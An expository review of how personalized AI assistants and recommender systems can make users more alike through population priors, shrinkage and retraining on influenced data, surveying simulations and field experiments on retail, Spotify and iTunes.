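# Homogenizing feedback loops in personalized AI models

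## How a model can learn from preferences it has shaped

Personalized AI models, such as chatbots that remember a customer's preferred tone or recommender systems that rank films by a viewer's history, adapt their output to each user. To do this, they estimate what the user likes, but they have almost no data on a new user. They therefore start from the population prior, which is what the model has learned from all users together and assumes about each one until it has evidence about that person. A homogenizing feedback loop would arise if this assumption changed what people do and developers then trained the next model on the resulting behavior. Users would look more alike with each new model, and developers could mistake this for a similarity that had always existed.

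Suppose a woman who writes in an uncommon style, with long, dry sentences and no pleasantries, asks an assistant to draft a reply to a client. The assistant has no information about her taste, so she gets the default output (what it produces when it hasn't been told a user's preferences), which is brisk and friendly because most users like that. She would have written it differently, but rewriting would take ten minutes and the draft is good enough, so she sends it, and the system logs the draft as accepted. A model that learns from such logs now has weak and misleading evidence that she likes brisk, friendly emails.

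Her decision is reasonable. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) describe in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* how they gave ChatGPT their paper and asked for an abstract. The result was functional but too long and wordy for their taste, and it left out the type of model they use. A more detailed prompt brought the abstract closer to what they wanted, but took more effort to write. In their mathematical model, users weigh that effort against the mismatch between the output and their preferences. People with common tastes accept the default and lose little, while people with very rare tastes find the assistant more trouble than it is worth and work alone. The users whose output ends up furthest from their own preferences fall between these two groups, and the woman with the dry sentences is probably one of them.

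### The four links

Her story contains four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The model leans toward the majority. To show this, researchers need to learn what a varied set of users prefer by some route other than the model, and then compare its output with those preferences. The misses have to point toward the average, since errors in random directions would not make anyone more alike.
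2. The model's output moves the user. How far depends on her conformity, the weight she gives to the model's output, as against her own preference, when she writes or chooses. The natural evidence is an experiment that gives the output to some people at random and withholds it from others.
3. The recorded preference changes. This is the choice, rating, edit or text that the system logs and may learn from, and the claim is that it departs from her underlying preference, what she would choose or endorse without the system's influence. Here one needs the log itself and, beside it, a measure of her preference taken away from the system.
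4. The next model learns from the record. Retraining means updating a model on data produced while an earlier version was in use. A company's account of its training data would show that the channel exists. To show an effect, someone would have to train the same model on influenced and on uninfluenced data and compare the two.

One step in the loop can happen without the next. A model's draft may sway a user whose chats are never used for training. A model may also strongly favor the majority's preferences, but if a user rewrites every line, the log records that user's preferences accurately and training on it corrects the bias. To show that the whole loop occurs, a study would have to follow one population through at least two rounds of retraining and compare it with a group whose data the model had not influenced.

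### How systems gather preferences

The standard method is to show a user two answers and log which one she picks. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a user picks answer A over answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. Developers then tune the assistant to produce answers with high scores.

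If all users share one reward model, its score hides their disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal reply and another who prefers a casual one. The shared model scores both replies about equally, which suits neither user. When one group is larger, the score favors that group's preference. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) compares using one model for everyone to assuming a single user whose preferences match the population average, and illustrates the loss with a guessing game. If 70% of users always prefer A and 30% always prefer B, a system that cannot tell users apart does best by always offering A, which is right for the 70% and wrong for the 30% every time. A system that can tell them apart could always be right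 for both groups.

Comparisons are tedious for users, so researchers have turned to ordinary conversation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that adapts a model using only a user's responses to its earlier outputs, without ratings or profiles. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) combines a user's long-term history with her reaction at each turn. *UPSHIFT* (2026) builds on the observation that users often reveal their preferences only when they ask for a revision. What counts as a reaction matters for the woman with the dry sentences, who asked for no revision. A system that learns only from revisions would have learned nothing about her that day, which is harmless, but other systems would have wrongly treated her silence as approval.

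Commercial assistants also keep memories. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps. Anthropic turns memory on by default for all Claude users, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, and Google's Gemini builds a profile of the user from past chats, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. A memory could hold a user to a style she accepted once, but it doesn't affect replies to other users unless the record is used in training. OpenAI states that it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models when the user has that setting on. By default, it does not train on content from its business, enterprise and education workspaces. The help page does not specify whether OpenAI treats an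 accepted draft as a sign that the user prefers its style.

### Why models borrow from other users

A typical user supplies only a handful of comparisons, far too few to train a separate model for that user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) tested ways of modeling preferences for users who had given fewer than ten comparisons. A method that shares structure across users beat a single common reward model by 10–15% on a standard measure of how well a model distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. Separate models for each user did poorly.

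Methods share information between users in several ways. In *LoRe* (2025), all users share a small set of basic reward functions, and a new user's few comparisons determine only how much weight each function gets. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on image generation, represents a user's weights as G + b, where G is common to the population and b is her personal deviation. The fitting procedure penalizes large b, so a user with little data stays near G and moves away only as her choices provide evidence that she differs. The benefit of sharing was modest for users with more data. For those with 31 to 60 training pairs, the method predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 76.4% without the shared part.

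Borrowing from other users' preferences can also hurt, depending on who the next user is. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) used a language model to simulate students who arrive one after another and choose between answers in different teaching styles. They scored each method by how much it reduced the avoidable loss from showing random pairs. On eight new student profiles, two methods that start every student from an estimated population mean scored 23, while a learner that treated each student in isolation scored 30. The researchers suggest that the mean probably fit these students badly. On two other sets, each of 350 students built from a shared pool of traits, one of the same two methods beat the isolated learner by 37 to 27 and by 38 to 28.

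### The arithmetic of shrinkage

Statisticians call the pull of an individual estimate toward the population average shrinkage. It is stronger when data on the individual are few or noisy. In its simplest form:

estimate = w × (the user's data average) + (1 − w) × (population mean)

w = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance / n)

The prior variance measures how much users' actual preferences differ. The noise variance measures how much a single observation scatters around a user's actual preference, and n is the number of observations. For example, suppose writing style is scored on a scale where the population mean is 0, and a user's data average 2, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 4. After one observation, w is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the estimate is 0.4. After sixteen, w is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and the estimate is 1.6.

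Shrinkage is more accurate over all users, even though an estimate of 0.4 looks badly wrong for someone whose data read 2. With one observation per user, using that observation as the estimate gives an average squared error of 4, and shrinkage reduces it to 0.8. *The Future of Indirect Evidence* (Efron, 2010) describes the classic demonstration, which used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 turns at bat in 1970. Moving every player's average toward the group average of .265 cut the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season to less than a third.

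Roberto Clemente, the best of the 18, had hit .400. The formula predicted .294, and he went on to hit .346. Efron named the difficulty after him: a low total error can hide poor performance on "genuinely unusual cases". The example is a little weaker than its fame suggests, because the raw average missed by .054 and the shrunken estimate by .052. But the errors were in opposite directions. The raw average was too high because of luck, which evens out over time, while the shrunken estimate was too low because Clemente was far from the mean, and it will be too low on average every season for such a player.

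The same holds on the style scale. After one observation, a user whose true preference is 2 will get an estimate of 0.4 on average. Her expected squared error is still lower than with her raw data (2.72 against 4). Only users beyond about 2.45 in either direction, roughly one in seventy if preferences follow a bell curve, would do better without shrinkage. So a shrunken estimate may well serve an unusual user, one whose preferences lie far from the population average on the trait in question, better than a raw one. But shrinkage pulls her estimate toward the majority, which is what matters for homogenization. Across the population, the estimates have a variance of 0.2, while the preferences have a variance of 1. A model that acts on these estimates will treat people as far more alike than they are, even before anyone's preferences have changed.

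How strongly the prior pulls a person's estimate toward the group is partly a modelling choice. Pericchi and Pérez (2011) point out in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* that the formula moves every case by the same proportion because it assumes that preferences follow a bell curve, on which extreme cases are very rare. If the prior allows for more extreme cases, the pull levels off or even fades as a person's data move away from the group.

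### When the error fades and when it stays

This is not yet a feedback loop. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the influence of the population mean approaches zero. With a hundred observations, the estimate for the user at 2 is 1.92. A model that starts with a wrong guess will correct itself if it then receives plenty of data that accurately reflects the user's preferences, so the unusual user is poorly served only while the model is learning.

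The problem starts if the system's drafts shift the data it learns from. Suppose she accepts sixteen drafts written for someone at 0.4, and the system logs each as her choice. Her data average is now 0.4, and the formula gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. More drafts of the same kind will bring the estimate up to 0.4 but no further, because extra data reduce random noise and do not correct this kind of error. Calculating the effect over many rounds, with users who only partly conform, takes longer.

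The damage can spread to people who never accepted a bad draft, because developers estimate the prior from the records of earlier users. If those records place unusual users on both sides of the average closer to it than they really are, the prior's mean may stay at 0 while its variance falls. If the variance halves, the weight on a newcomer's first observation drops from 0.2 to 0.11. Puech and colleagues note that later users in the tutoring simulation can benefit only from the log that the system itself created. However, their simulated students have fixed preferences, and the answers they see do not sway them.

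Fixed data can stabilize a model that is retrained on data it has influenced. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses language models retrained on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. In the idealized case where each new model reproduces the distribution of its training data, a relatively small amount of high-quality real data is enough to keep the sequence stable. By analogy, an unusual user who sometimes writes without help, or edits heavily, gives the system a stable signal of her own preferences. The analogy fails if the system cannot distinguish text she wrote from text she merely accepted.

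### What becomes alike

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, remark that recommender systems may change what users consume without changing their underlying preferences, especially over short periods. The data used to train or test a system then mix users' own preferences with the effects of earlier recommendations, a problem called algorithmic confounding. A change in behaviour is enough for the feedback loop. The woman with the dry sentences can keep her taste for life while the record fills up with brisk emails. If she stopped using the assistant, her old style would come back. If she had come to like the new style, the old one would not come back, and it would be harder to say that the record was wrong.

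Homogenization here means that users become more alike. This is different from each user's own choices becoming narrower, and the two can move in opposite directions. For example, two listeners might each split their time between jazz and metal. If a recommender leads one to play only jazz and the other only metal, each listens more narrowly and they no longer have anything in common. If it instead gives both the same playlist of ten genres, each hears more variety, but they now listen to the same music. A study therefore has to compare users with one another to show homogenization, and evidence that individual users' choices have narrowed is not enough. Chaney and colleagues make this comparison by dividing the number of items two users have both consumed by the number that at least one of them has consumed.

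The measured effect also depends on which users one compares. Chaney and colleagues compare each simulated user with her nearest neighbour, the user the system represents most similarly, and with a random user. A system that recommends whatever is popular makes everyone more alike, while one that learns groups of tastes can make people more like others in their own group. Chaney and colleagues suspect that the "tyranny of majority" and the echo chamber are the same problem, in which a system relies too heavily on its model of its users. Writing assistants may behave similarly. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which personalized assistants can settle on several separate norms if their updates include feedback from each author, or on a single shared norm without that feedback. Several norms preserve more variety than one, but they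 help an unusual user only if one of them is close to her own.

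## Simulated recommender systems and repeated retraining

On a live platform, nobody can see what a user would have chosen without the recommendations. In a simulation, the researcher writes each user's underlying preferences into the program and can then run the same users under different recommenders. But the researcher also has to decide how users respond to a recommendation, and that decision can determine much of the result. In most of these simulations, users become more alike, but for different reasons, and some of those reasons would not apply to an assistant that drafts emails.

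### One hundred users and six recommenders

Chaney and colleagues simulate a community of 100 users on a platform that adds ten new items at every step. Each item has a fixed value, or utility, for each user, which depends on how well its attributes match her tastes. Some tastes are more common than others. At every step each user picks one item, which she can't pick again later. She multiplies what she knows of each item's utility by a factor for its place in the recommended list, and takes the item with the highest product:

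choice = the item with the largest (known utility × rank^−0.8)

The tenth item on the list has a factor of about 0.16, so she will pick it over the first only if she thinks it is worth more than six times as much to her. This formula fixes her conformity and is the same for all users. Chaney and colleagues chose the exponent to approximate how real click rates fall with rank, and report that their results held for other exponents. On average, a user knows 98% of an item's utility before she picks it, so she is hardly ever mistaken about what she likes and takes a worse item mainly because it is near the top of the list.

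Four of the six recommenders resemble real ones. The popularity recommender shows everyone the same list, with the most consumed items first. Content filtering matches items' attributes to each user's learned tastes, and social filtering uses what a user's connections have consumed. Matrix factorization compresses the table of who consumed what into a few hidden factors per user and per item, then recommends items whose factors fit the user's. The other two recommenders are included for comparison. One lists items in random order. The other, the ideal recommender, ranks items by their true utility for the user, which is possible only because the researchers set that utility themselves. All results are averages over ten random seeds, each of which generates a separate community.

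Some similarity between users is desirable, since two people who love westerns should both end up watching the best ones. Chaney and colleagues therefore take the overlap between each user and her nearest neighbor and subtract the overlap the same two users would have had under ideal recommendations. If two users have each consumed 50 items and have 20 in common, their overlap is 20 out of 80 distinct items, or 0.25. If they would have had 10 in common under ideal recommendations, the baseline is 10 out of 90, or 0.11, and the excess is 0.14.

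### Training once and training at every step

Chaney and colleagues compare two training schedules. In the simpler one, the platform shows only new items for 50 rounds, the researchers train each recommender once, and the users then choose for another 50 rounds. Soon after the training, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but this difference then faded. A likely reason is that a recommender trained once can rank only the items that existed when it was trained. Each user works through the items near the top of her list, and the newer items she sees in between are unranked.

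In the other schedule, the researchers retrained every recommender in every round after a ten-round opening phase, using all the data so far. This time the excess overlap kept growing under every recommender except the random one, without a matching rise in utility. Randomly paired users also overlapped more than they did under ideal recommendations, so the effect was not confined to users with similar tastes. It was largest for the popularity recommender and smallest for content filtering, with matrix factorization and social filtering in between.

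Repeated retraining seems to be the cause, but the two schedules differ in other ways. The retrained recommender can rank the latest items, and it starts with 10 rounds of data collected without its influence, while the other starts with 50. A cleaner test would retrain the same recommender just as often on choices that users had made without it. Chaney and colleagues come closest to this in a preliminary trial, in which reweighting the data reduced homogenization and raised utility. They also mention 1,000 time intervals in one passage, although each schedule adds up to 100 rounds, so it would be unwise to infer the speed of convergence from their results.

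Some users lost more than others. Under each recommender, users who got less utility relative to the ideal generally had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbor. Chaney and colleagues take this to mean that homogenization can push some users into worse choices, and suggest that the users who suffer most may be those whose tastes the recommender's few factors describe badly. This fits the worry about unusual users, but it is a correlation. Describing a user's tastes badly could both lower her utility and raise her overlap, without the overlap causing the loss.

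Similarity between users is different from concentration on popular items. Chaney and colleagues found that matrix factorization and content filtering homogenized users to a similar degree, but that matrix factorization spread consumption less evenly across items. A company that tracked only the share of its traffic going to bestsellers could therefore miss a change in how similar its users were.

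The simulation holds users' tastes fixed, so it can show only that their behavior converges. It also assumes that an item's rank influences what users choose and that developers retrain on those choices. It shows that these two assumptions, combined with ordinary recommenders, are enough to make users behave more alike than their tastes warrant.

### Confounded data in tests of recommenders

Algorithmic confounding affects how developers judge a recommender as well as how they train it. They usually test a model by training it on part of a log of user behavior and measuring how well it predicts the rest. If an earlier recommender shaped the log, this test favors models that resemble it. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a film site whose published ratings many researchers use. The site recommends films by collaborative filtering, which infers a user's tastes from the behavior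 of other users, so collaborative filtering models will probably score well on its data. The same problem could hide a homogenizing loop from developers, because users become easier to predict as they conform to the recommendations, which raises the measured accuracy.

Earlier recommendations also complicate any simulation that starts from real logs. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) started with a million MovieLens ratings from 6,040 users and treated them as the users' initial preferences, although the site's own recommendations had presumably influenced some of the ratings.

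### A minority that accepts what ranks high

Mansoury and colleagues studied how a feedback loop affects a minority of users. In their data, men were 72% of the users and supplied 75% of the ratings. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender and produced a list of films for every user. They then drew films from each list, with higher-ranked films more likely to be drawn, estimated the user's rating for each one, and added it to the user's profile. They did this with three recommenders: one that showed everyone the most popular films they hadn't yet seen, one that relied on similar users, and one based on factorization.

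Mansoury and colleagues tested whether the groups became more alike by comparing the mix of film genres in men's and women's profiles, using a measure that is zero when two mixes are identical. The difference between men and women fell sharply under all three recommenders. Women's profiles moved toward the whole population's initial mix, while men's moved slightly away from it. Women's profiles also moved further from their own starting point than men's did. The researchers attribute this to men's share of the ratings, because the population average was close to male tastes from the beginning and the recommenders mostly favored films that men had rated.

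Their algebra shows how the drift builds up. Let D be the number of ratings in the data, K the number that users add in a round, and θ the amount by which the recommended films are more popular, on average, than the films already in the data. The average popularity in the data then rises in that round by

K × θ / (D + K)

If each of the 6,040 users added ten films in the first round, for example, the average would rise by about 6% of θ. The drift is slow when the log is long, but it continues while θ is above zero. The derivation assumes that θ stays above zero, meaning that the model leans toward the majority in every round.

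The simulated users also have very little power to resist the recommendations. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a user can choose something she loves from far down the list. Here, the chance that she accepts a film depends only on its position, and nothing enters her profile from outside the list. Her own taste matters only through the profile that the recommender learns from. Convergence is unsurprising under these rules, and the popularity recommender makes it almost certain. The result is a much better description of someone who approves every draft unread than of someone who edits.

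Part of the gap between the sexes may also come from how much data each user had. Women started with about 144 ratings each and men with about 174, so adding the same number of films would change a woman's profile more. This sparse-data problem would also affect a user with ordinary tastes and a short history. Mansoury and colleagues stress that they measured a shift in how the system represents users, not in what users intrinsically like.

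### Convergence without retraining

Users can become more alike even if the recommender never learns from them. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, drop the assumption that users know what they like. Their simulated users face 200 items arranged in a circle, with similar items side by side, and try 20 of them. The value of an item to a user has two parts:

value = personal part + β × common part

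The common part is the same for all users, and β sets how much it matters. A user learns an item's value only by trying it, but the result also tells her something about nearby items. In one of the researchers' examples, a user expects a value of 0 from each of four items, then finds that one is worth 0.5. She now expects 0.25 from its two neighbors and 0.125 from the item on the far side, so she tries a neighbor next. Without recommendations, users who find something good tend to stay close to it, so each user's range narrows and different users settle in different parts of the circle.

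The recommender in this model has access from the outset to the common part of every item's value, which it combines with the user's own beliefs to make a personalized recommendation. Users then try a wider range of items than they would alone, but they also overlap more with one another, because the same information leads them to the same items. The overlap grows with β. At β = 0, users' values have nothing in common, so the recommender has no useful information to give them. Users follow the recommendations because they are informative, and on average they are better off as a result.

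Aridor and colleagues also ran an oracle with access to each user's exact value for every item. Overlap under the oracle was higher than without recommendations but lower than under the ordinary recommender, so the choice of baseline matters. If the baseline is users choosing alone, even perfect recommendations count as homogenizing, because uninformed users miss good items that they would all have enjoyed. Chaney and colleagues' measure instead uses an oracle as the baseline and counts only the excess overlap. This excess arises because the recommender has precise information about what users value in common but only their own guesses about the rest. An assistant with a detailed population prior and no evidence about the individual user is in a similar position, though an email writer usually knows her own style better than these simulated users know the items.

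### Popularity as a misleading sign of quality

In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) study the information a recommendation gives the user. They place 1,000 users and a growing stock of items on a line representing genre, with most users near the middle. An item's utility is its quality minus its distance from the user's preferred genre. Users have only rough impressions of quality and genre, so they also use whatever signal the recommender provides. The researchers ran 100 rounds with each of seven recommenders and repeated the full simulation 15 times.

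They separately measure how much users differ from one another and how varied each user's consumption is, two quantities that earlier studies had tied together. The first is the variance across users of the average genre each one consumed, and the second is the mean spread of genres within each user's consumption. When the recommender reported how often people had consumed each item, users became much more alike, but the variety within each user's consumption hardly changed on average. The users at the edges of the genre range moved furthest, toward the genres in the middle. Giving more weight to the choices of similar users did not prevent this.

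A consumption count reflects both an item's quality and its closeness to majority taste. Most users are near the middle, so a mediocre item there can collect more users than an excellent item at the edge. Users read the count as a sign of quality and choose accordingly, which raises the count further. When Anwar and colleagues had the recommender report each item's true genre instead, the pull toward the middle disappeared. Users stayed closer to their own preferences and differed more from one another than they did with no recommendations.

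Assuming that all users combine the signals with the same weights probably makes the pull on unusual users too strong. It means that someone with unusual tastes trusts the count as much as someone with typical tastes does. A real listener with odd tastes may well learn that the charts don't predict what she likes and discount them. She could do the same with an assistant whose drafts are always too cheerful, but only if ignoring them takes little effort.

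Anwar and colleagues also tested a recommender that shows which items are popular relative to others in their genre. Each user's range became much wider, but all the users' averages moved toward the middle because everyone was now choosing popular items from every genre. They regard a population as most homogeneous when users differ little from one another and each also has a narrow range. The definition used here concerns only differences between users, so this recommender counts as homogenizing too.

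The items that become popular in a feedback loop may not be the ones most people preferred at the start. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated agents who chose among recommended items according to an underlying preference model, and fed those choices back into the recommender as training data. The recommender made errors, and an item's popularity varied widely between runs. This result does not show how alike the agents became, but it suggests that a loop could draw users toward a style that became common partly by accident, and that would therefore be a poor guide even to the majority's taste.

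### Tastes that change with exposure

All of these simulations either keep underlying preferences fixed or start from a log without modeling how tastes might change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models preferences that change. A user has a level of interest in each of 100 items, and the recommender shows her five at a time. The higher her interest in an item, the more likely she is to click on it. Her interest then changes by a small amount specific to that item, in one direction if she clicks and in the opposite direction if she does not.

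Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item that the system keeps showing will eventually go beyond any limit. Roughly, it is enough for interest to always have some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low. In their simulation, four of the five recommenders quickly narrowed both the items shown and the user's strongest interests to about five items. Showing items at random also pushed interests to extremes, but much more slowly. Continuous random exploration and a growing stock of items slowed the process, and in some cases stopped it.

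This is strong narrowing, but there is only one user, so it doesn't show whether people become more alike. That would depend on whether the same items are habit-forming for everyone.

Jiang and colleagues also analyze a simpler rule, in which interest after each exposure is (1 + k) times the previous interest, plus a constant b. When k is positive, interest becomes ever more extreme unless it starts at exactly −b/k. When k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k from any starting point. They apply the rule to a single user, but it also works for two. If k is −0.1 and b is 0.1 for both users, and they start at 3 and −2, their interests both approach 1, and the gap between them shrinks from 5 to about 1.7 after ten exposures. Whether exposure makes people more extreme or more moderate therefore matters to whether their tastes converge. A simulation can't settle which effect exposure has,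 because the researcher chooses the sign of k.

### Shopping records and language models

Recent simulations use more realistic data. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) used Amazon shopping data and periodically retrained several recommenders as simulated purchases came in. The feedback loop made each customer's purchases more varied, but reduced variety across all customers and concentrated demand on a few popular products. Customers' purchase profiles became increasingly similar under some recommenders but not all. Chaney and colleagues had a stronger result, finding excess similarity under every recommender except the random one, but the two studies used different baselines, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

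*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports a different pattern for individual users. Its simulation combines users' intrinsic preferences with recommendations and periodically retrains the recommender. With the adoption rate (how readily users follow recommendations) held fixed, the variety of each user's consumption fell over time under every recommender and on every dataset. This may conflict with the Amazon result partly because the two findings rest on different comparisons. Following recommendations more often can take a user beyond her habits even if the recommendations become narrower with every retraining, so the researchers separate these two effects. They criticize earlier simulations for relying on explicit ratings, leaving out periodic retraining and testing only a few recommenders. The first two criticisms don't apply to Chaney and colleagues, who recorded choices and retrained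 in every round.

Some researchers now simulate recommenders that use language models. *EchoTrace* (2026) sets the share of influenced data directly. In each period, a fraction α of the items added to a user's log comes from the model's recommendations, and the rest are drawn at random from the user's real activity in that period. The model is then retrained on the result, and the process repeats. Here α represents conformity, and raising it step by step could show how much of a user's own behavior must remain in the log to keep the model close to her. The design leaves out how months of recommendations might change what she would do by herself, because her real activity is fixed.

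The design also includes a route to homogenization that older recommenders lacked, because a language model writes user profiles that are used to train the recommender. Suppose the model describes a woman who watches slow Hungarian dramas as someone who "enjoys acclaimed films". The description is true, but it would fit millions of people, so a recommender trained on it would be less likely to distinguish her from them. This could happen even if she ignored every recommendation.

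Other simulations use language models as the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) compares traditional recommenders with generative ones, which produce a code for the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The simulated users are language-model agents with a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what they have seen. The researchers track the variety of items the agents see and how concentrated the recommender's item codes become. Such agents can react to a recommendation in more ways than a formula with a rank factor allows. But the same model simulates every user, and if it gives them similar tastes despite their different personas, they may make similar choices whatever the recommender does. Running the same agents without a recommender would show how similar their choices are to begin with.

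## Field studies of recommender systems

A company that runs a recommender can hide its recommendations from some customers, or show them cruder ones, and compare what the groups buy or play. Because the company observes how people respond, it doesn't have to assume a formula for their behavior. But it still has no baseline for how similar its customers ought to be. It also has a commercial reason to keep the test short, since customers who get worse recommendations may buy less.

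Recommendations have made users more alike in some field studies and less alike in others. Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the comparison group saw and how much people consumed.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analyze an experiment on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers. For two weeks in August 2013, the retailer randomly divided 1,138,238 visitors into three groups. One group, about 77% of visitors, saw no recommendations. The other two saw a panel of recommendations on each product page, based on what the product's viewers had also viewed for one group and what its buyers had also bought for the other.

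Lee and Hosanagar used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly purchases were spread across the retailer's product subcategories. The coefficient is 0 when every subcategory sells equally and approaches 1 when a few account for nearly all sales. It was higher with either kind of recommendation than with none. With purchase-based recommendations, the best-selling subcategory accounted for 5.6% of purchases instead of 2.2%, and the top five for 14.5% instead of 10.0%. The coefficient rose in 15 of the retailer's 16 departments, although the difference was statistically significant in only seven. It rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for home and pet products and stayed at 0.74 for clothing.

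The variety of each customer's purchases did not change consistently. A small change would have been hard to detect, because only 16,774 visitors bought anything and most of them bought a single item. But in movies, individual customers bought a wider range of genres while sales as a whole became more concentrated. Fleder and Hosanagar had used a theoretical model in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009) to show that this can happen when a recommender pushes each person toward new products but pushes many people toward the same ones. Lee and Hosanagar give the same explanation for their results. Less popular products sold more with recommendations than without, but popular products gained even more.

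Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, report the opposite pattern for podcasts. Their experiment ran for two weeks in April and May 2019 and covered 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. Each saw a shelf of ten podcasts on the app's home screen. Users in the control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of their gender, age group and country. For users in the treatment group, a neural network picked the ten using their music history and demographic details.

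The personalized recommendations raised the number of podcasts played per user by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried a podcast at all. Holtz and colleagues then sorted the plays of everyone who had played at least one podcast into 13 categories. They measured each listener's range by Shannon entropy, which is zero when all plays fall in one category and rises as they spread over more. Entropy was 11.51% lower with personalized recommendations. The difference between listeners, measured by how far each one's mix of categories lay from the average mix, was 5.96% higher.

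Holtz and colleagues attribute the contrast with the retail experiment to differences in the algorithms, settings and measures. The control groups also matter, because the retailer's saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a list of podcasts that people in the same demographic group liked. That list didn't depend on the listener's own behavior, so it was very close to a population prior narrowed to the group. The podcast experiment therefore shows the effect of replacing a guess about the group with evidence about the individual. Listeners became less alike, as the arithmetic of shrinkage would suggest. Both lists may still have made listeners more alike than they would have been with no list.

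Spotify's category tags may also explain part of the podcast result. A podcast can carry several tags, and Holtz and colleagues split each play evenly among them. If half the listeners play one show tagged only as comedy and the other half play one tagged only as news, each listener has a range of zero and differs from the average mix. If they all play one show with both tags instead, each has a wider range and matches the average exactly, even though everyone has still played just one show. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell how much of the narrowing comes from shows with fewer tags. Such shows could also account for some of the larger differences between listeners.

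The two groups of podcast listeners also included different kinds of users, because the personalized recommendations drew in people who would not otherwise have played a podcast. The researchers estimate that the range of podcasts played still fell among users who would have listened either way. This estimate does not cover the differences between listeners.

### Buying more and buying alike

What people consume can overlap more simply because each person consumes more. In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) separated this effect from a change in what people choose. They studied a free iTunes add-on that suggested songs by the six artists most similar to the one playing. When installed, the add-on also collected the history of the user's music library, so the researchers could see what each user had acquired before getting any recommendations.

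One study compared 858 users who installed a music recommendation add-on in March 2007 with 858 similar users who installed it in May or later. It measured both groups in January and February and again in March and April, before the later adopters had the add-on. Any song added to a user's library counted as a purchase. The early adopters' purchases rose from 97,226 songs to 173,088, while the later adopters' fell from 106,431 to 97,553. The share of pairs of users with at least one artist in common rose from 24% to 46% among the early adopters and stayed at about 20% among the later adopters.

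Someone who buys nearly twice as many songs is more likely to have an artist in common with another buyer, even if their tastes haven't changed. To remove this effect, Hosanagar and colleagues randomly sampled the later purchases to match the number of earlier ones. With this correction, the share of early-adopter pairs with an artist in common rose from 24% to 35%. This increase exceeded that of later adopters by 10 percentage points, down from 23 without the correction. A little over half of the extra overlap therefore came from buying more songs, and the rest from a more similar mix of artists.

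Purchases also became less concentrated even as users grew more alike, with the Gini coefficient across artists falling from 0.897 to 0.879 at equal volume. This makes the retail result harder to interpret, because Lee and Hosanagar measured concentration and did not compare customers. Their result is still suggestive, since two people who each buy one item are more likely to buy from the same subcategory when a few subcategories account for most sales.

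A feedback loop probably did not cause the iTunes result. The add-on's measure of similarity between artists gave 90% of the weight to information about the music and 10% to users' behavior, so new purchases could have done little to change its suggestions even if it had learned from them. The mechanism looks more like the one in Aridor and colleagues' simulation, where people's choices overlap because they receive the same information.

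*Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) gives evidence in the other direction. People who adopted Spotify listened to a larger set of music, which by itself raises the expected overlap. After an adjustment for this, adoption made their listening less similar. The effect grew over time and was stronger among heavy users, so it was not just due to the service's novelty. But besides recommending music, Spotify lets listeners try obscure albums without paying for each one, and this may account for much of the difference from the iTunes users.

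### Narrower listening

A recommender can narrow each person's choices whether or not it makes people more alike. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied what more than 100 million people listened to over 28 days in July 2019. They used over 850 million playlists to place songs in a mathematical space, where songs that people often put together lie close to one another. A listener has a wide range if her songs lie far from the center of her own listening. For the vast majority of users, the songs they searched for or played from their own collections covered a wider range than those that playlists and radio stations chose for them.

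Anderson and colleagues also compared listening in July 2018 and July 2019. Users whose range widened over the year shifted from algorithm-driven listening toward their own playlists. The researchers caution that recommendations may not be the cause, because people may use recommendations when they want more of the same and search for themselves when they want a change. The algorithm-driven category also includes charts and editors' playlists, which could make listeners more alike in ways that a measure of each listener's range would not detect.

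Individual range was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.56 between users' scores in July 2018 and a year later. This is some, but not very strong, evidence against the kind of rapid collapse that Jiang and colleagues simulated. The correlation shows that users kept roughly the same order relative to one another, which could happen even if everyone's range shrank.

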